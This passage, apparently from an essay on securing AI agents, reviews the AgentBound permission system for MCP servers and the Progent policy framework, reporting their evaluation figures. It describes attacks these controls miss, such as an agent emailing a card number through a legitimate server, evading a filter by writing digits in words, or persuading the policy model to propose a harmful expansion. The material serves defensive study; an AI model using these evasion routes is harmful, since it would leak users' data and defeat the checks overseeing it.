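*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentBound, which limits the files, network connections and other resources that an MCP server may use. AgentBound generates each server's list of permissions from the server's source code. The researchers sent 96 lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied accepted 80.9% without changes. Enforcing the permissions added 0.6 milliseconds on average. AgentBound could stop a malicious payment server from reading the user's other files, but it could not stop the agent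 from emailing a card number through a legitimate server. With an error rate of about one in five, the generated lists also still need human review.

A company can reduce the work by writing a few fixed rules for its most sensitive operations and letting a model write the rest. Progent supports this with generic policies, which it applies before task-specific ones. For example, a company could forbid any outgoing email that contains a 16-digit number. An agent might evade the rule by writing the number in words, so the company would still need the response filter.

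### Users who approve everything

Any control that asks for approval fails if the user stops reading the requests, as many users do, according to Invariant Labs.

Shi and colleagues tested this by having Progent approve every expansion automatically, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.0%. This is encouraging, but the solver can't have been responsible, since Progent approved every expansion it detected. The protection came from the policy-writing model, which rarely proposed a harmful expansion. Nothing further would have stopped an attack that persuaded the model to propose one.

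Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but this result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would, for instance, never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. It shows what careful review can achieve but doesn't establish how well a busy, ordinary user would do.

Progent's more practical contribution is to ask the user for approval less often. Only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would have seen few requests. The wording of those requests also matters, because a user may not understand a rule about the arguments of `send_email`. If the program shows her the auditor's address and the complete message, she has a fair chance of noticing her own card number in it.
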